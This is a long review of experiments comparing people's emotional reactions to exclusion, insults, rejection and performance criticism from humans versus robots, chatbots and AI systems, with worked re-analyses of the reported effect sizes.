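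*Who ignores you matters* (Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, 2026) adds the missing comparison with a human. In this preregistered study of 117 people, a coworker in a manufacturing setting either included or excluded the participant. The coworker was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Exclusion threatened belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence. The effects were strongest with the human and weakest with the industrial robot, so the relative effect for robots is below 1.

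When people explained the exclusion in their own words, they tended to attribute the human's behaviour to personal reasons, such as dislike, and the robot's to a mechanical or programming problem. They also rated the excluding human as less likeable and less intelligent than the excluding robots. People have no reason to take a machine's fault as a judgement of their worth, so the difference in their explanations could be why the robots hurt them less. They could also have come up with those explanations afterwards, because the robots had bothered them less.

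Arlinghaus and colleagues see their results as a challenge to CASA. The results may conflict less with the computer studies than they seem to, because people can easily excuse a factory robot that ignores them, since industrial robots are not supposed to make conversation and do break down. A player in a ball-tossing program only has to throw the ball to somebody, so when it keeps choosing the other player, the choice looks deliberate. People who thought of their coworker as more human also reacted more strongly, feeling better when it included them and worse when it didn't.

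### A crude alarm

Williams uses evolution to explain why people respond similarly to exclusion by different sources. Our ancestors depended on their groups for protection, so anyone who failed to notice being shut out might die, while a false alarm did much less harm. Natural selection should therefore have produced a system that responds with pain to the slightest hint of exclusion. In this model, the first response is the same whoever or whatever causes it. People then consider who left them out and why, which affects how they cope.

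If that is right, exclusion by a computer triggers the alarm before the person has considered that it is a computer. The relative effect should be close to 1 at first and then fall as people think it over. Zadro and colleagues interpret their results this way. Williams also cites experiments in which exclusion by supporters of a despised group, the Australian Ku Klux Klan, hurt just as much as exclusion by people whose political views were similar to the participant's. Exclusion hurt even when every catch cost the player 50 cents.

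In a brain-scanning experiment that Williams describes, participants first watched two others play because their own computer was supposedly not connected yet. Later, the other two players deliberately left them out. An area of the brain that responds to physical pain was more active in both cases, especially when the exclusion was deliberate. But the same area also responds when events don't match expectations, and the researchers asked about distress only during the deliberate exclusion. The scans therefore can't show that the connection problem hurt anyone's feelings.

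The pooled Cyberball data don't fit well with the idea that the first reaction to exclusion is an alarm that ignores circumstances. Hartgerink and colleagues, one of whom is Williams, looked at 52 experiments that combined exclusion with a second variable, such as who the other players were. If the first reaction ignores circumstances, the second variable should matter little at first and more later. On the first measure, it changed the effect of exclusion by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.64). On the last measure, the change was only 0.20, and the interval just included zero. Journals may have favoured experiments that found such changes, which would inflate the first figure. The data still suggest that circumstances, including the source of the exclusion, can matter from the beginning. They don't show that circumstances matter less later on, because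 the intervals overlap.

Weschke and Niedeggen (2013), in *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*, recorded brain activity during the game. Half of their 30 participants played the usual internet version and were told that the other players were human. The other half thought they were playing with two people in the same room. Everyone played a fair game first and then one in which they got only 17% of the throws. Afterwards they rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that the other players were computer-generated. For the unfair game, the internet group averaged 4.07 and the group with people in the room averaged 2.40, so the internet players mostly didn't believe that they were playing with humans.

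Both groups felt left out anyway. The first two columns of figures show how much worse people scored in the unfair game than in the fair one. The ratio divides the internet group's change by the other group's:

| Measure | Internet group | People in the room | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belonging | 1.27 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Self-esteem | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.73 |
| Meaningful existence | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
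| Control | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Negative mood | 4.07 | 2.63 | 1.54 |

Mood is scored from 4 to 20 and the others from 1 to 5. None of the differences between the groups was significant. With 15 people in each group, one would expect noise to produce ratios from 0.60 to 1.73. The ratio also only roughly measures the relative effect, since the groups differed in who was physically with them as well as in what they believed.

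If participants in other experiments are as sceptical as Weschke and Niedeggen's, much of the similarity between the effects of human and computer exclusion could be due to people not believing that the "human" players were real. The ratings may overstate this disbelief, because people gave them after the game and had stronger doubts when thinking about the unfair round than the fair one. Some may have decided that no real person would treat them like that.

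The brain recordings did differ between the groups. An early response, 130 to 210 milliseconds after the participant caught the ball, shrank during exclusion when the other players were in the room but did not change significantly in the internet group. So who is playing, or at least whether they are present, can affect the brain within about a fifth of a second. That is hard to reconcile with an alarm that at first responds the same way whatever the source. However, this brain response followed catching the ball, and the alarm is supposed to respond to being passed over.

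### How much of the score comes from the game

A player who is left out has nothing to do for several minutes, can't influence the game and doesn't get the turns they expected. This is unpleasant whether the other players are people or computers. If it accounts for most of the need-threat score, exclusion by people and exclusion by computers will produce similar scores for reasons that have little to do with social pain.

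Suppose exclusion by people lowers a score by 1.5 points, 1 point from sitting idle and 0.5 from feeling unwanted. If exclusion by a computer causes the same idleness but only half the feeling of being unwanted, the score drops by 1.25 points. The measured effect is then 83% as large (1.25 / 1.5), although the social part has halved. Detecting that difference would require a third version of the game, in which participants miss the same throws for an obviously impersonal reason, such as a lottery deciding every throw.

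In Erel and colleagues' study, how often the robots threw the ball accounted for about 80% of the variation in people's sense of control, going by the reported statistics, compared with about half for belonging and a quarter for self-esteem. One of the control items was "I feel that I am able to do what I want", and a person waiting for two robots to throw them a ball can't do what they want. Erel and colleagues also point out that people expect technology to respond to them and serve them. Because a machine that ignores its user breaks that expectation, being excluded by one could be more annoying than being excluded by a stranger, and this could hide the fact that it is less hurtful.

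The rarity of catches during exclusion has an effect of its own. In Weschke and Niedeggen's recordings, a later brain response to catching the ball grew during exclusion by about the same amount in both groups. They link this response to how unexpected an event is, and a catch is more surprising when it happens less often. This part of the reaction would probably occur with any source of exclusion, including a malfunctioning machine.

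Boredom is a less convincing explanation. It should get worse as the game goes on, but Hartgerink and colleagues found a large effect of exclusion across games of different lengths and with different numbers of throws. However, the experiments varied so much in other ways that a modest influence of length could have gone unnoticed. Disappointment at losing something valuable can't explain why people minded missing throws that would have cost them money, but boredom might, since they still had nothing to do while the others played.

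The most direct evidence against a purely mechanical explanation is an experiment by Law and Williams, which Williams describes in the review. They removed the human features from a game like Cyberball and didn't ask players to visualise anything. Players who were left out showed no distress, even though they had as little to do as players left out of Cyberball, unless they imagined agents acting of their own will. Nobody had assigned them to think that way, so those who did may have been more easily upset to begin with.

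## Insults and personal rejection from chatbots and robots

Experiments with insults avoid one of the main problems with Cyberball, which is that participants sit idle while they wait for the ball. But rudeness is harder to standardise than ball throws, because a put-down that fits one person's remark makes no sense after another's. Ludlage points out in the Leiden bachelor's thesis that used the four-group design that few studies vary both the tone of a conversation and its believed source. The thesis study is small but close to the experiment needed to answer the question.

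### Four minutes with a rude partner

The 104 participants chatted about everyday subjects with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. In the rude groups, the model looked for something to argue about in whatever people said. The prompts gave examples, such as telling someone who loves cooking that cooking wastes time, or a gym-goer that workouts are pointless. The prompts also banned slurs, threats and hate speech, so the hostility was fairly mild.

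Afterwards, participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5. The average of the six is their negative affect:

| Believed partner | Polite chat | Rude chat | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.41 |
| Chatbot | 1.75 | 2.65 | 0.90 |

The rude chatbot bothered people roughly two thirds as much as the rude "human" did (a relative effect of 0.90 / 1.41, or about 0.64). The chatbot's effect was still large, at about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for the "human".

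The two rises differ by 0.51 points, and the interaction was not significant (*p* = .121). With a within-group variance of 0.656 and groups of 20, 24, 25 and 35 people, the standard error of the difference is √(0.656 × (1/20 + 1/24 + 1/25 + 1/35)) ≈ 0.32. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.14 to 1.15.

The interval includes zero, so the two kinds of rudeness may have upset people equally. It also includes a gap of more than a point, which is most of the effect of human rudeness. Given the uncertainty in both rises, the chatbot's rudeness could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1 times as upsetting as the human's. With these group sizes, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the chatbot's rudeness was about a third as upsetting as the human's. Detecting a gap the size Ludlage observed would take about 320 people.

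### Anger and the other feelings

The average hides some variation between the six feelings:

| Feeling | Rise with "human" | Rise with chatbot | Relative effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | 2.07 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| Irritable | 2.07 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| Upset | 1.86 | 1.34 | 0.72 |
| Nervous | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Guilty | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Distressed | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The interaction was significant only for anger (*p* = .034). The rude chatbot made people angry, but only a little more than half as angry as the rude human did.

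In the abstract, Ludlage nevertheless writes that it made no difference to participants' emotions whether they believed they were talking with a human or a bot. That is too strong even for the overall score, where the data fit a large difference as well as they fit none, and the anger result contradicts it. (The thesis's own discussion does report that people were angrier with the human.)

The anger result is also uncertain. Ludlage tested twelve feelings, six positive and six negative, and twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" result when there is nothing to find. A test of all twelve feelings together found no sign of an interaction (*p* = .497). Every negative feeling did rise more with the human, but this supports the result less than six independent measures would, because the same people gave all six ratings and someone who is angry will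 usually be irritable as well. Anger is also the feeling one would expect to depend most on the source, since people are usually angry *at* someone.

Positive feelings, by contrast, fell more after the rude chatbot (0.59 points) than after the rude human (0.28), a relative effect of about 2. Much of this difference comes from pride. People were prouder after a rude chat than a polite one if they thought their partner was human, and less proud if they thought it was a chatbot. Ludlage suggests that people who argued with a rude human felt that they had stood up for themselves. Without pride, the relative effect falls to about 1.3. Even with pride included, the interaction was far from significant (*p* = .356).

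### Were the two partners equally rude?

The groups differed in more than whether participants believed they were talking to a human or a chatbot. The rude human was "Tom", supposedly a 35-year-old taking part in the same experiment. Tom's prompt instructed the model to make the other person genuinely upset, to escalate if they stayed calm, and to tell them they were overreacting if they didn't. The chatbot's prompt lacked these instructions, although it included some harsh lines, such as "only naive people think that". If Tom was ruder, his wording explains part of the gap between the human and the chatbot, and the true relative effect is closer to 1 than 0.64 is.

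The difference in reply speed may have had the opposite effect. Tom's replies appeared at the pace of human typing, so a 20-word reply took about 23 seconds, while the chatbot could answer immediately. In a chat of fixed duration, the chatbot therefore had time for more rude remarks.

Doubts about the cover story also raise the ratio. If the ten people who questioned whether their partner was human reacted as others did to the chatbot, and were split evenly between the polite and rude chats, then Tom's rudeness raised negative affect by about 1.56 points among those who believed he was human, and the ratio would be 0.58.

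The groups were also uneven, with 20 people in the rude chat with a human and 35 in the polite chat with a chatbot. Random assignment can produce this difference, but Ludlage counts only people who completed the study. If more people quit the chat with Tom than the one with the rude chatbot, those who stayed were probably harder to upset, and the results would understate the effect of human rudeness.

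These problems bias the results in different directions, and nobody can tell from the results which problem mattered most. The comparison between polite and rude is far more certain than the comparison between human and chatbot. Rudeness alone can make a chatbot annoying, even when it works properly and people know it is a chatbot.

### Why some people laughed

Participants also described the chat in their own words. Several who knew they were talking to a chatbot found its rudeness funny, and some enjoyed its "sassy" attitude. A few wrote that they recognised the provocation and didn't take it personally. Others in the same group felt judged, offended or sad. People who thought they were talking to a human mostly reported irritation or a feeling of being attacked, and some said their adrenaline rose. Ludlage had ChatGPT summarise these answers and did not count them, so it isn't clear how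 many people were amused.

Amusement affects how to interpret the average relative effect of 0.64. Everyone may have been about two thirds as upset by the chatbot as they would have been by a human. Alternatively, about a third of people may have laughed off the hostility completely, while the rest were as upset as a human would have made them. In that case, many people get no protection from knowing that the source is a machine.

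The ratings are only weak evidence of a mixture. Irritability varied about twice as much after the rude chatbot (a standard deviation of 1.56) as after the rude human (0.75). But it varied almost as much after the polite chats as after the rude chatbot, and the scores for the rude human averaged 4.15 out of 5, which left them less room to vary.

Participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of different styles of chatbot feedback, were similarly divided over a chatbot that challenged them. One was "startled" by its "aggression", and others called it snarky, crass or rude. Some found it playful. One didn't take it seriously because it felt more like "a comedic routine", and another was annoyed that it was trying to sound human instead of giving useful information. A rude chatbot may therefore fail to hurt people if they think it is joking or badly made.

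A rude customer-service bot is less likely to amuse people, because they turn to it when they already have a problem. In *The Impact of AI Customer Service Incivility on Consumer Service Experience*, Chen and Quan studied incivility by AI agents on shopping platforms using the critical incident technique, in which people describe experiences that stood out for them. This method is good for finding out what kinds of rudeness people object to, but it can't show how often rudeness hurts, because people tend to forget incidents that didn't bother them. The same applies to complaints about chatbots on social media, such as those from Weibo users in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) who were angry at what they saw as a bot's sarcasm.

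### Rejected by a robot after a game

A rejection, unlike a passing insult, is a decision about the person. In *The bionic blues*, Nash, Lea and colleagues (2018) had people play Connect 4 against a human-sized robot. Afterwards, the robot told some players that it would like to see them again, told others that it would not, and said nothing about meeting again to a third group.

Rejected players had lower self-esteem than accepted players and players who heard nothing. The latter two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that rejection lowered self-esteem rather than acceptance raising it. Studies without a group that hears nothing, like the virtual-reality experiments on exclusion, can't distinguish between these two effects.

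Mashable's *Being rejected by robots makes people sad* (2017) describes a robot called Baxter, which had a screen with a face that could blink. One of the 147 players swore at it. The outburst suggests that this player took the robot's rejection as more than a line of programmed speech, though it doesn't prove that the player was hurt.

*The effects of exclusion by a robot on self-esteem and prosocial behaviour* (Lea, 2016), a master's thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, describes either the same experiment or a very similar one. Baxter told one in three players that they were boring to play with. Their self-esteem fell, but the rejection had no significant effect on their willingness to volunteer afterwards. Lea predicted that rejection would hurt people more if they tended to see human qualities in things, but did not find this. Since Lea is an author of both works, they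 shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

Nash and colleagues also found no effect of rejection by the robot on negative attitudes towards robots or on opposition to using them in everyday life. Players apparently thought less of themselves but not of robots, which is a little surprising if they resented what the robot had said. One possible reason is that they took Baxter's verdict as information about how well they had played. People might consider a robot that plays Connect 4 a competent judge of their play, even if they doubt that it can like or dislike anyone.

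No human rejected anybody in this experiment, so it rules out a relative effect of zero and leaves the rest open.

*Avoidant humanoid robotic gaze leads to feeling ostracized* tested a milder, wordless kind of rejection with 183 people. Either a human or a humanoid robot looked directly at the participant or looked away. When the human or the robot looked away, participants felt more ostracised, were in a worse mood and felt less close to their partner. Their self-esteem also fell on an indirect measure, which is harder to explain by people saying what they think the researchers want to hear. But finding an effect with each partner doesn't show that the two effects are equal in size. In Ludlage's figures, both the human and the chatbot clearly upset people, but one may have upset them much more than the other.

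### An opponent that runs the player down

A hostile machine can also affect how well people perform a task. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 40 people play 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper encouraged half of the players and disparaged the other half, with remarks like "I have to say you are a terrible player".

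In each round, the player chose one of eight gates, gaining points if it was unguarded and losing points if it was guarded. The screen showed the chance that each gate was guarded. Pepper's remarks had nothing to do with how well people were playing, but players did not see their results until the end, so they had no score to refute the remarks with. One player whom Pepper disparaged said that the robot "kept making me doubt myself".

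Roth and colleagues used a number, λ (lambda), to measure how rationally people played. They assumed that the probability of choosing a gate is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the gate's average value in points. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably the player picks the best gate. The value of λ was 0.51 for the disparaged players and 0.58 for the encouraged ones. A disparaged player was therefore 1.66 times as likely to choose a given gate as a gate worth one point less, and an encouraged player was 1.79 times as likely.

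That difference is small, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The disparaged players also didn't win fewer games, beating the robot in 16 of 20, compared with 15 of 20 for the encouraged players.

A second game gives further reason for doubt. About ten players stayed for it, and Pepper switched to the opposite tone with each of them. In their first game, the players Pepper disparaged had played more rationally than those it encouraged (0.39 against 0.23), the reverse of the overall result. The same players were still ahead in the second game, when Pepper encouraged them and disparaged the others (0.49 against 0.30). They were probably better at the game. If differences in skill can produce a gap of that size in a small group, they could also produce a gap of 0.07 between two groups of 20.

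The evidence that Pepper affected people's feelings is better. Disparaged players were less happy after the game than encouraged players (*p* = .037) and liked the activity less (*p* = .008). But the study had no silent or neutral robot, so the difference may come as much from encouragement raising people's mood as from disparagement lowering it. Any talking may also have put people off. Twelve players thought the robot was trying to distract them, including four it had encouraged.

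ScienceAlert notes that the results match earlier findings that trash talk can worsen people's play. But the experiments used different games, insults and players, so it is still unclear whether Pepper's remarks do as much harm as a person's.

One disparaged player disliked some of Pepper's remarks but added, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". This fits Ludlage's data, where people's beliefs about the source affected their anger more than their distress. People may excuse a machine and still feel bad about what it said. A single comment and a tentative statistical result are weak evidence, but this would explain why people often say that a machine's insults shouldn't bother them and then find that they do.

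### Insults that people ask for

None of the people in these experiments had asked for the hostility, but many chatbot users ask ChatGPT and similar programs to "roast" them, meaning to mock them inventively. TechRadar's *Instagram users are begging ChatGPT to roast their photos* reports that hundreds of thousands of Instagram users had joined one version of this trend.

A request changes what an insult means. An unexpected "you are an idiot" is a contemptuous attack, while the same words in a requested roast are a performance. Of the parts of an insult that Struiksma and colleagues distinguish, the request removes the contempt but leaves the unpleasant word and the unflattering description. A requested insult should therefore hurt less than an unrequested one, whether it comes from a person or a machine, but it can still hurt if the description is accurate.

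Users' accounts partly support this. In TechRadar's *I tried letting ChatGPT roast me*, the results range from gentle teasing to vicious takedowns, and some people say theirs hurt them deeply. The writer of Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt* expected to laugh, but the chatbot touched on a real and recurring self-doubt. ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, so it had more personal material to use than a stranger would. Both articles are by professional technology writers, who may favor hurtful roasts because they make better stories.

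Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that rude or confrontational AI can sometimes be good for people, for example by making them question their assumptions or building resilience. To design it responsibly, they propose that users should consent, that the system should take account of the time and the user's state of mind, and that the hostility should have a frame, such as a role-play or a stated purpose. They suspect the benefits depend on the user ultimately being in control.

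Cai and colleagues draw mostly on their own experience. They tried a game in which the AI delivers personal insults and the player has to agree with them creatively, and a program that harshly criticises every idea it receives. One of them kept using the critic regularly for brainstorming. Another told an AI about a personal difficulty and got the flippant reply that there were better things to do, which led them to put down the phone and do something else. But a model told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that they probably weren't serious about it. The researchers knew what they had asked for and could stop at any time. They did not measure distress or compare the AI with a human critic.

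Control could also affect comparisons between humans and machines in which nobody asks for insults. Most people can close a chatbot's window easily but find it awkward to walk out on a person. If a rude chatbot hurts less, that may be because it is easier to leave rather than because people discount a machine's opinion. Ludlage's design partly removes this difference, because the chat lasted about four minutes whoever the partner seemed to be, and the model had instructions to keep talking if the participant tried to say goodbye.

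To study the effect of consent, an experimenter could randomly assign half of the participants to press a button marked "roast me" before being insulted, and insult the other half without warning. The insults would use the same words, but some participants in each group would believe they came from a human and others from a chatbot. Random assignment is needed because people who enjoy being teased would be more likely to choose to be roasted. If the gap in hurt between human and chatbot insults were smaller among those who pressed the button, much of the extra hurt from a human's unrequested insult would probably come from the contempt behind it.

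## Criticism and blame for poor performance

Unlike an insult, criticism of someone's work makes a claim that may be true. An employee who learns that they rank in the bottom fifth of their department can resent whoever told them and still wonder whether the figure is right. Companies increasingly use AI to track employees' work, evaluate it and recommend improvements, as Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, so such criticism may now come from a program. Whether people believe it came from an AI or a human seems to affect which emotion they feel as well as how strongly they feel it. A single measure of how much AI criticism hurts relative to human criticism can therefore mislead, because the same criticism may hurt less from an AI in one way and more in another.

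### A bad score from a person or a robot

*The Critical Robot* (Marx, Könczöl and colleagues, 2024) tested 72 people, mostly students, on a memory task. Letters appeared one at a time, and people pressed a key when a letter matched the one three steps earlier. People find it hard to judge their own performance on this task, so the researchers could assign feedback at random. Half the participants heard that they had done better than 87% of other people, and the other half heard that 81% of people had done better than them. The feedback came from either a human experimenter or Pepper, the type of robot that disparaged players in Roth and colleagues' game. A researcher in another room controlled what Pepper said.

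The table shows how people's bodies responded in the 20 seconds after the verdict, compared with when they were resting:

| Measure | Praise from human | Praise from robot | Criticism from human | Criticism from robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin conductance level | 4.60 | 0.32 | 3.15 | 2.84 |
| Brief skin conductance responses | −4.00 | −9.35 | −4.82 | −8.06 |
| Heart rate | 1.70 | −0.68 | 4.41 | −1.49 |

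Praise raised skin conductance levels much more when it came from the human, while criticism raised them about equally from either source. Marx and colleagues suggest that people mainly learn from criticism that they fell short, whoever delivers it, whereas praise from a person also shows that the person approves of them.

The other two measures don't fit this explanation. People criticized by the human had more of the brief skin responses than people criticized by the robot, and their heart rate was about 6 beats per minute higher (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11). So robot and human criticism had similar effects on only one of the three measures. Even on that measure, the confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, because each group had only about 18 people.

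Praise from the human raised skin conductance at least as much as criticism did, and people who found the experimenter or robot warmer had stronger skin responses. Some of the difference in skin response between the human and the robot may therefore come from being with another person rather than from hurt.

Self-esteem is a closer measure of hurt, and the source of the feedback made no significant difference to it. On a five-point scale of how people felt about their performance, the average went from 3.77 to 3.92 after criticism from the human and from 3.88 to 3.86 after criticism from the robot. Praise raised it by 0.19 when it came from the human and 0.40 when it came from the robot. Since criticism from either source didn't noticeably lower self-esteem, the experiment can't show which one hurts it more. People may not have taken the feedback very seriously. They had responded correctly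 to about 80% of the letters, and on average they rated how well the feedback reflected their performance at only 3.01 out of 5.

Marx and colleagues also report that people were more motivated when the robot gave the feedback. But those working with the robot were already more interested in the task before they received any feedback, so the difference was not a reaction to praise or criticism.

### More shame from a manager, more self-doubt from an AI

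Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 772 employees in total for *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*. They measured two kinds of harm separately, shame (feeling ashamed, humiliated and disgraced) and the loss of self-efficacy (the belief that one can do the task or job).

In the first two experiments, one in China and one in the United States, participants imagined working for a media company. They read a monthly report, from either their supervisor or an AI system, that ranked them in the bottom 30% of their department and described their work as late and full of errors. In the third experiment, also in China, participants first did a short task, thinking up ideas for a company coffee area. They then received a made-up evaluation, from either "Manager Wang" or an AI system, that also placed them in the bottom 30%.

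The averages below are on scales from 1 to 5, and each gap is in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures:

| Experiment | Shame: leader | Shame: AI | Gap | Self-efficacy: leader | Self-efficacy: AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, imagined job (293 people) | 3.59 | 3.34 | 0.23 | 2.61 | 2.37 | 0.24 |
| United States, imagined job (207) | 3.47 | 3.05 | 0.44 | 3.45 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
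| China, real task (272) | 3.04 | 2.67 | 0.39 | 2.83 | 2.46 | 0.37 |

In each experiment, criticism from the leader caused more shame than criticism from the AI, but criticism from the AI left people with less belief in their own ability. All six differences were significant.

None of the participants received neutral feedback or praise, so the relative effect can't be calculated exactly, but the ends of the scales limit it. If people would score 1 for shame, the lowest possible score, without criticism, the relative effect in the American experiment would be (3.05 − 1) / (3.47 − 1) = 0.83. If they would score higher than 1 without criticism, the relative effect would be lower. The averages therefore imply a relative effect on shame of at most 0.90, 0.83 and 0.82 in the three experiments. Self-efficacy can't be higher than 5, so the same reasoning gives relative effects on self-efficacy of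 at least 1.10, 1.53 and 1.17. These limits ignore sampling error and assume that people would start from the same level with both sources.

Li and colleagues attribute the shame to the employee's relationship with their leader, which makes the leader's criticism feel more personal. They attribute the self-doubt to the AI's apparent objectivity. An employee can blame a manager's criticism on a bad mood or favouritism, but criticism that seems to be based purely on data is harder to dismiss. This fits Mishra's suggestion that people take a computer's praise and blame at face value.

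If objectivity is the reason, criticism from an AI should do more damage to people who trust AI more. Li and colleagues expected it to do more damage to people who think they know a lot about AI. In the third experiment, they gave everyone a quiz about AI and told them, at random, that they had scored better than either 90% or 10% of people. Among those led to think they knew a lot, self-efficacy was 3.07 after the manager's criticism and 2.40 after the AI's. Among those led to think they knew little, it was 2.61 after the manager's and 2.52 after the AI's.

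As predicted, the gap was larger for the supposed experts, mainly because they kept more confidence than the supposed novices after the manager's criticism. After the AI's criticism, their self-efficacy was only 0.12 points lower than that of the supposed novices, a difference well within the range of chance. Hearing that they had beaten 90% of people on a quiz may have boosted the supposed experts' confidence in general, and this boost apparently lasted after the manager's criticism but not after the AI's. That is some evidence that an AI's criticism is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that knowing about AI is the reason.

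The results for shame are easier to interpret. The supposed novices felt much less ashamed after the AI's criticism (2.50) than after the manager's (3.15), while the supposed experts felt about the same after both (2.82 and 2.93). People may need to take AI seriously before its criticism can make them ashamed.

Li and colleagues also asked how likely people were to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about being absent. In the American experiment, people were about 0.3 points less inclined to withdraw after criticism from the AI than after criticism from a human. Li and colleagues describe the loss of self-efficacy, and the withdrawal it leads to, as a "dark side" of AI feedback, and lower self-efficacy after the AI's criticism did account for 0.12 points more withdrawal. But lower shame accounted for 0.10 points less, and neither feeling explained a further reduction of 0.34 points.

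### The evidence on anger

*Shame or Anger?* (2026) contains a scenario experiment and a separate survey, both in China. In the experiment, 265 employees read about Chen Yu, a software engineer whose company had classed ten of its 200 engineers as "below standard". Either a manager and his team or an AI system made the decision. The company announced the results on its internal platform without scores or reasons. Participants then rated how Chen Yu would feel, not how they would feel themselves.

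They expected Chen Yu to be more ashamed after the manager's verdict (3.57 out of 5) than after the AI's (2.88), and slightly angrier after the AI's (2.25) than after the manager's (2.05). The gap in shame is large, at about 0.89 standard deviations, and the gap in anger is small, at about 0.27. (The paper gives Cohen's *d* as 0.777 for shame and 0.762 for anger, but these figures are the standard deviations by which the differences should be divided. The printed value therefore makes the difference in anger look nearly three times as large as it is.)

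Both averages for anger are close to 2, which means "disagree", so participants mostly didn't expect Chen Yu to be angry. One of the three anger items was about feeling "upset", which a person can be without being angry. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people associate an AI's criticism with anger, though it is good evidence that they associate a manager's criticism with shame.

The survey covered 659 employees at nine companies. Those who got more negative feedback from their leader reported more shame (a correlation of 0.55), and those who got more from an AI system reported more anger (0.33). However, the analysis tested only those two relationships. Comparing the sources would also require testing whether criticism from a leader was less closely related to anger. The survey also counted very mild feedback, such as a reminder about an unfinished task.

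The study did not assign these employees to an AI or a human source, and their answers may partly reflect their habits in filling in questionnaires. Anger had a correlation of 0.88 with "prevention-oriented job crafting" (changing one's work to avoid its demanding or stressful parts). That is about as high as the reliability of the two scales allows, so they may have measured nearly the same thing.

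In the survey, criticism from an AI was more strongly related to anger among people who distrusted algorithms. Among those who distrusted algorithms least, the estimated link from AI criticism through anger to avoiding difficult work was close to zero.

The finding of greater anger at an AI seems to contradict Ludlage's experiment, in which a rude chatbot made people less angry than a rude human did. The situations may explain the difference. An appraisal can affect someone's pay and career, so an unfair one can make them angry even if nobody despises them. They may also be angry with the company for letting a program judge them. Ratings of how angry Chen Yu would feel don't separate anger at the AI from anger at the people who installed it.

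### Objective, unfair or both

One proposed explanation is that criticism from a human causes shame because it threatens a person's standing with others. The other two concern criticism from an AI, which may cause self-doubt because it seems objective, or anger because it seems rigid and unfair. The first explanation is compatible with either of the others, but those two are harder to combine, because a person who thinks a verdict is unfair has a good reason not to doubt themselves.

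Both explanations could be right about different people, if those who trust algorithms lose confidence and those who distrust them get angry. They could also apply to different parts of one appraisal. A system might count an employee's late deliveries correctly but not take into account that the employee was covering for a sick colleague. The employee might accept the count and still be angry about the conclusion. Researchers could test whether the explanations compete by measuring confidence and anger in the same people. If they do compete, those who lose the most confidence should be the least angry. Li and colleagues didn't measure anger, and *Shame or Anger?* didn't measure confidence.

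The evidence on fairness is more direct but mixed. In *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022) first gave 60 people positive, negative or no feedback from a human on a cognitive task. Negative feedback made people feel worse but did not impair their performance on later tasks. In a second experiment, 89 people took an ability test and then received negative feedback from a human or a computer, or no feedback.

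This time they used destructive feedback, which is typically vague and inconsiderate, may contain threats, and blames poor performance on the person. That makes it closer to hostility than a percentile score is. It stressed people whether it came from the human or the computer, and again their later performance did not suffer. People rated the computer's feedback as less fair.

Unlike most of the experiments on criticism, this one included a group without feedback, so it shows that a computer's criticism is stressful in itself. With about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a medium-sized difference between computer and human criticism, so it doesn't show that the two are equally stressful. Performance was unimpaired, but this isn't evidence that the criticism was harmless. Thuillard and colleagues argue that people can protect their performance after criticism, but that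 doing so has a downside.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* that people rated an AI's criticism as fairer than a manager's. They ran four experiments with 598 people in China and measured fairness in two of them. On a seven-point scale, the AI's criticism scored 5.31 in one experiment, compared with 4.84 for the manager's, and 6.14 in the other, compared with 5.74.

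The kind of fairness may matter. Wang and colleagues asked participants, among other things, whether the feedback was biased or impartial, while Thuillard and colleagues were interested in interpersonal fairness, which concerns how considerately people are treated. A person can find a computer both impartial and inconsiderate. Wang and colleagues also told participants that assessment experts had designed the AI's criteria, which probably made the AI seem more trustworthy.

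Their results give less support to the idea that people doubt themselves because an AI seems more accurate. People rated the AI's criticism and the manager's as about equally accurate (3.80 for the AI and 3.78 for the manager in one experiment, 5.48 and 5.33 in the other). If people do find an AI's criticism harder to dismiss, it may be because they can't blame it on dislike rather than because they think it is more accurate.

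### When criticism makes people try harder

Wang and colleagues mainly studied how much people wanted to improve after criticism. In the first experiment, people imagined being sales representatives and read that their performance was below average. They were more motivated to improve when this feedback came from an AI system (5.49 out of 7) than when it came from a manager (4.94).

The later experiments compared two types of task. Some people worked on problems with calculable answers, such as forecasting sales. Others worked on problems that need judgement, such as settling a conflict between colleagues. Everyone then learned that they had done worse than about 80% of the others. The table shows their motivation to improve:

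| Experiment | Calculation: manager | Calculation: AI | Judgement: manager | Judgement: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New employees' test | 4.60 | 5.71 | 6.13 | 5.63 |
| Competition with results by email | 4.35 | 5.60 | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| Managers' assessment by live chat | 5.09 | 6.19 | 6.43 | 5.95 |

Criticism from the AI was more motivating than criticism from the manager for calculation tasks. The reverse was true for judgement tasks, though the difference there was not significant in the email experiment. In the live-chat experiment, trained staff posing as either the manager or the AI read the answers and wrote specific comments, but everyone still received the same overall score.

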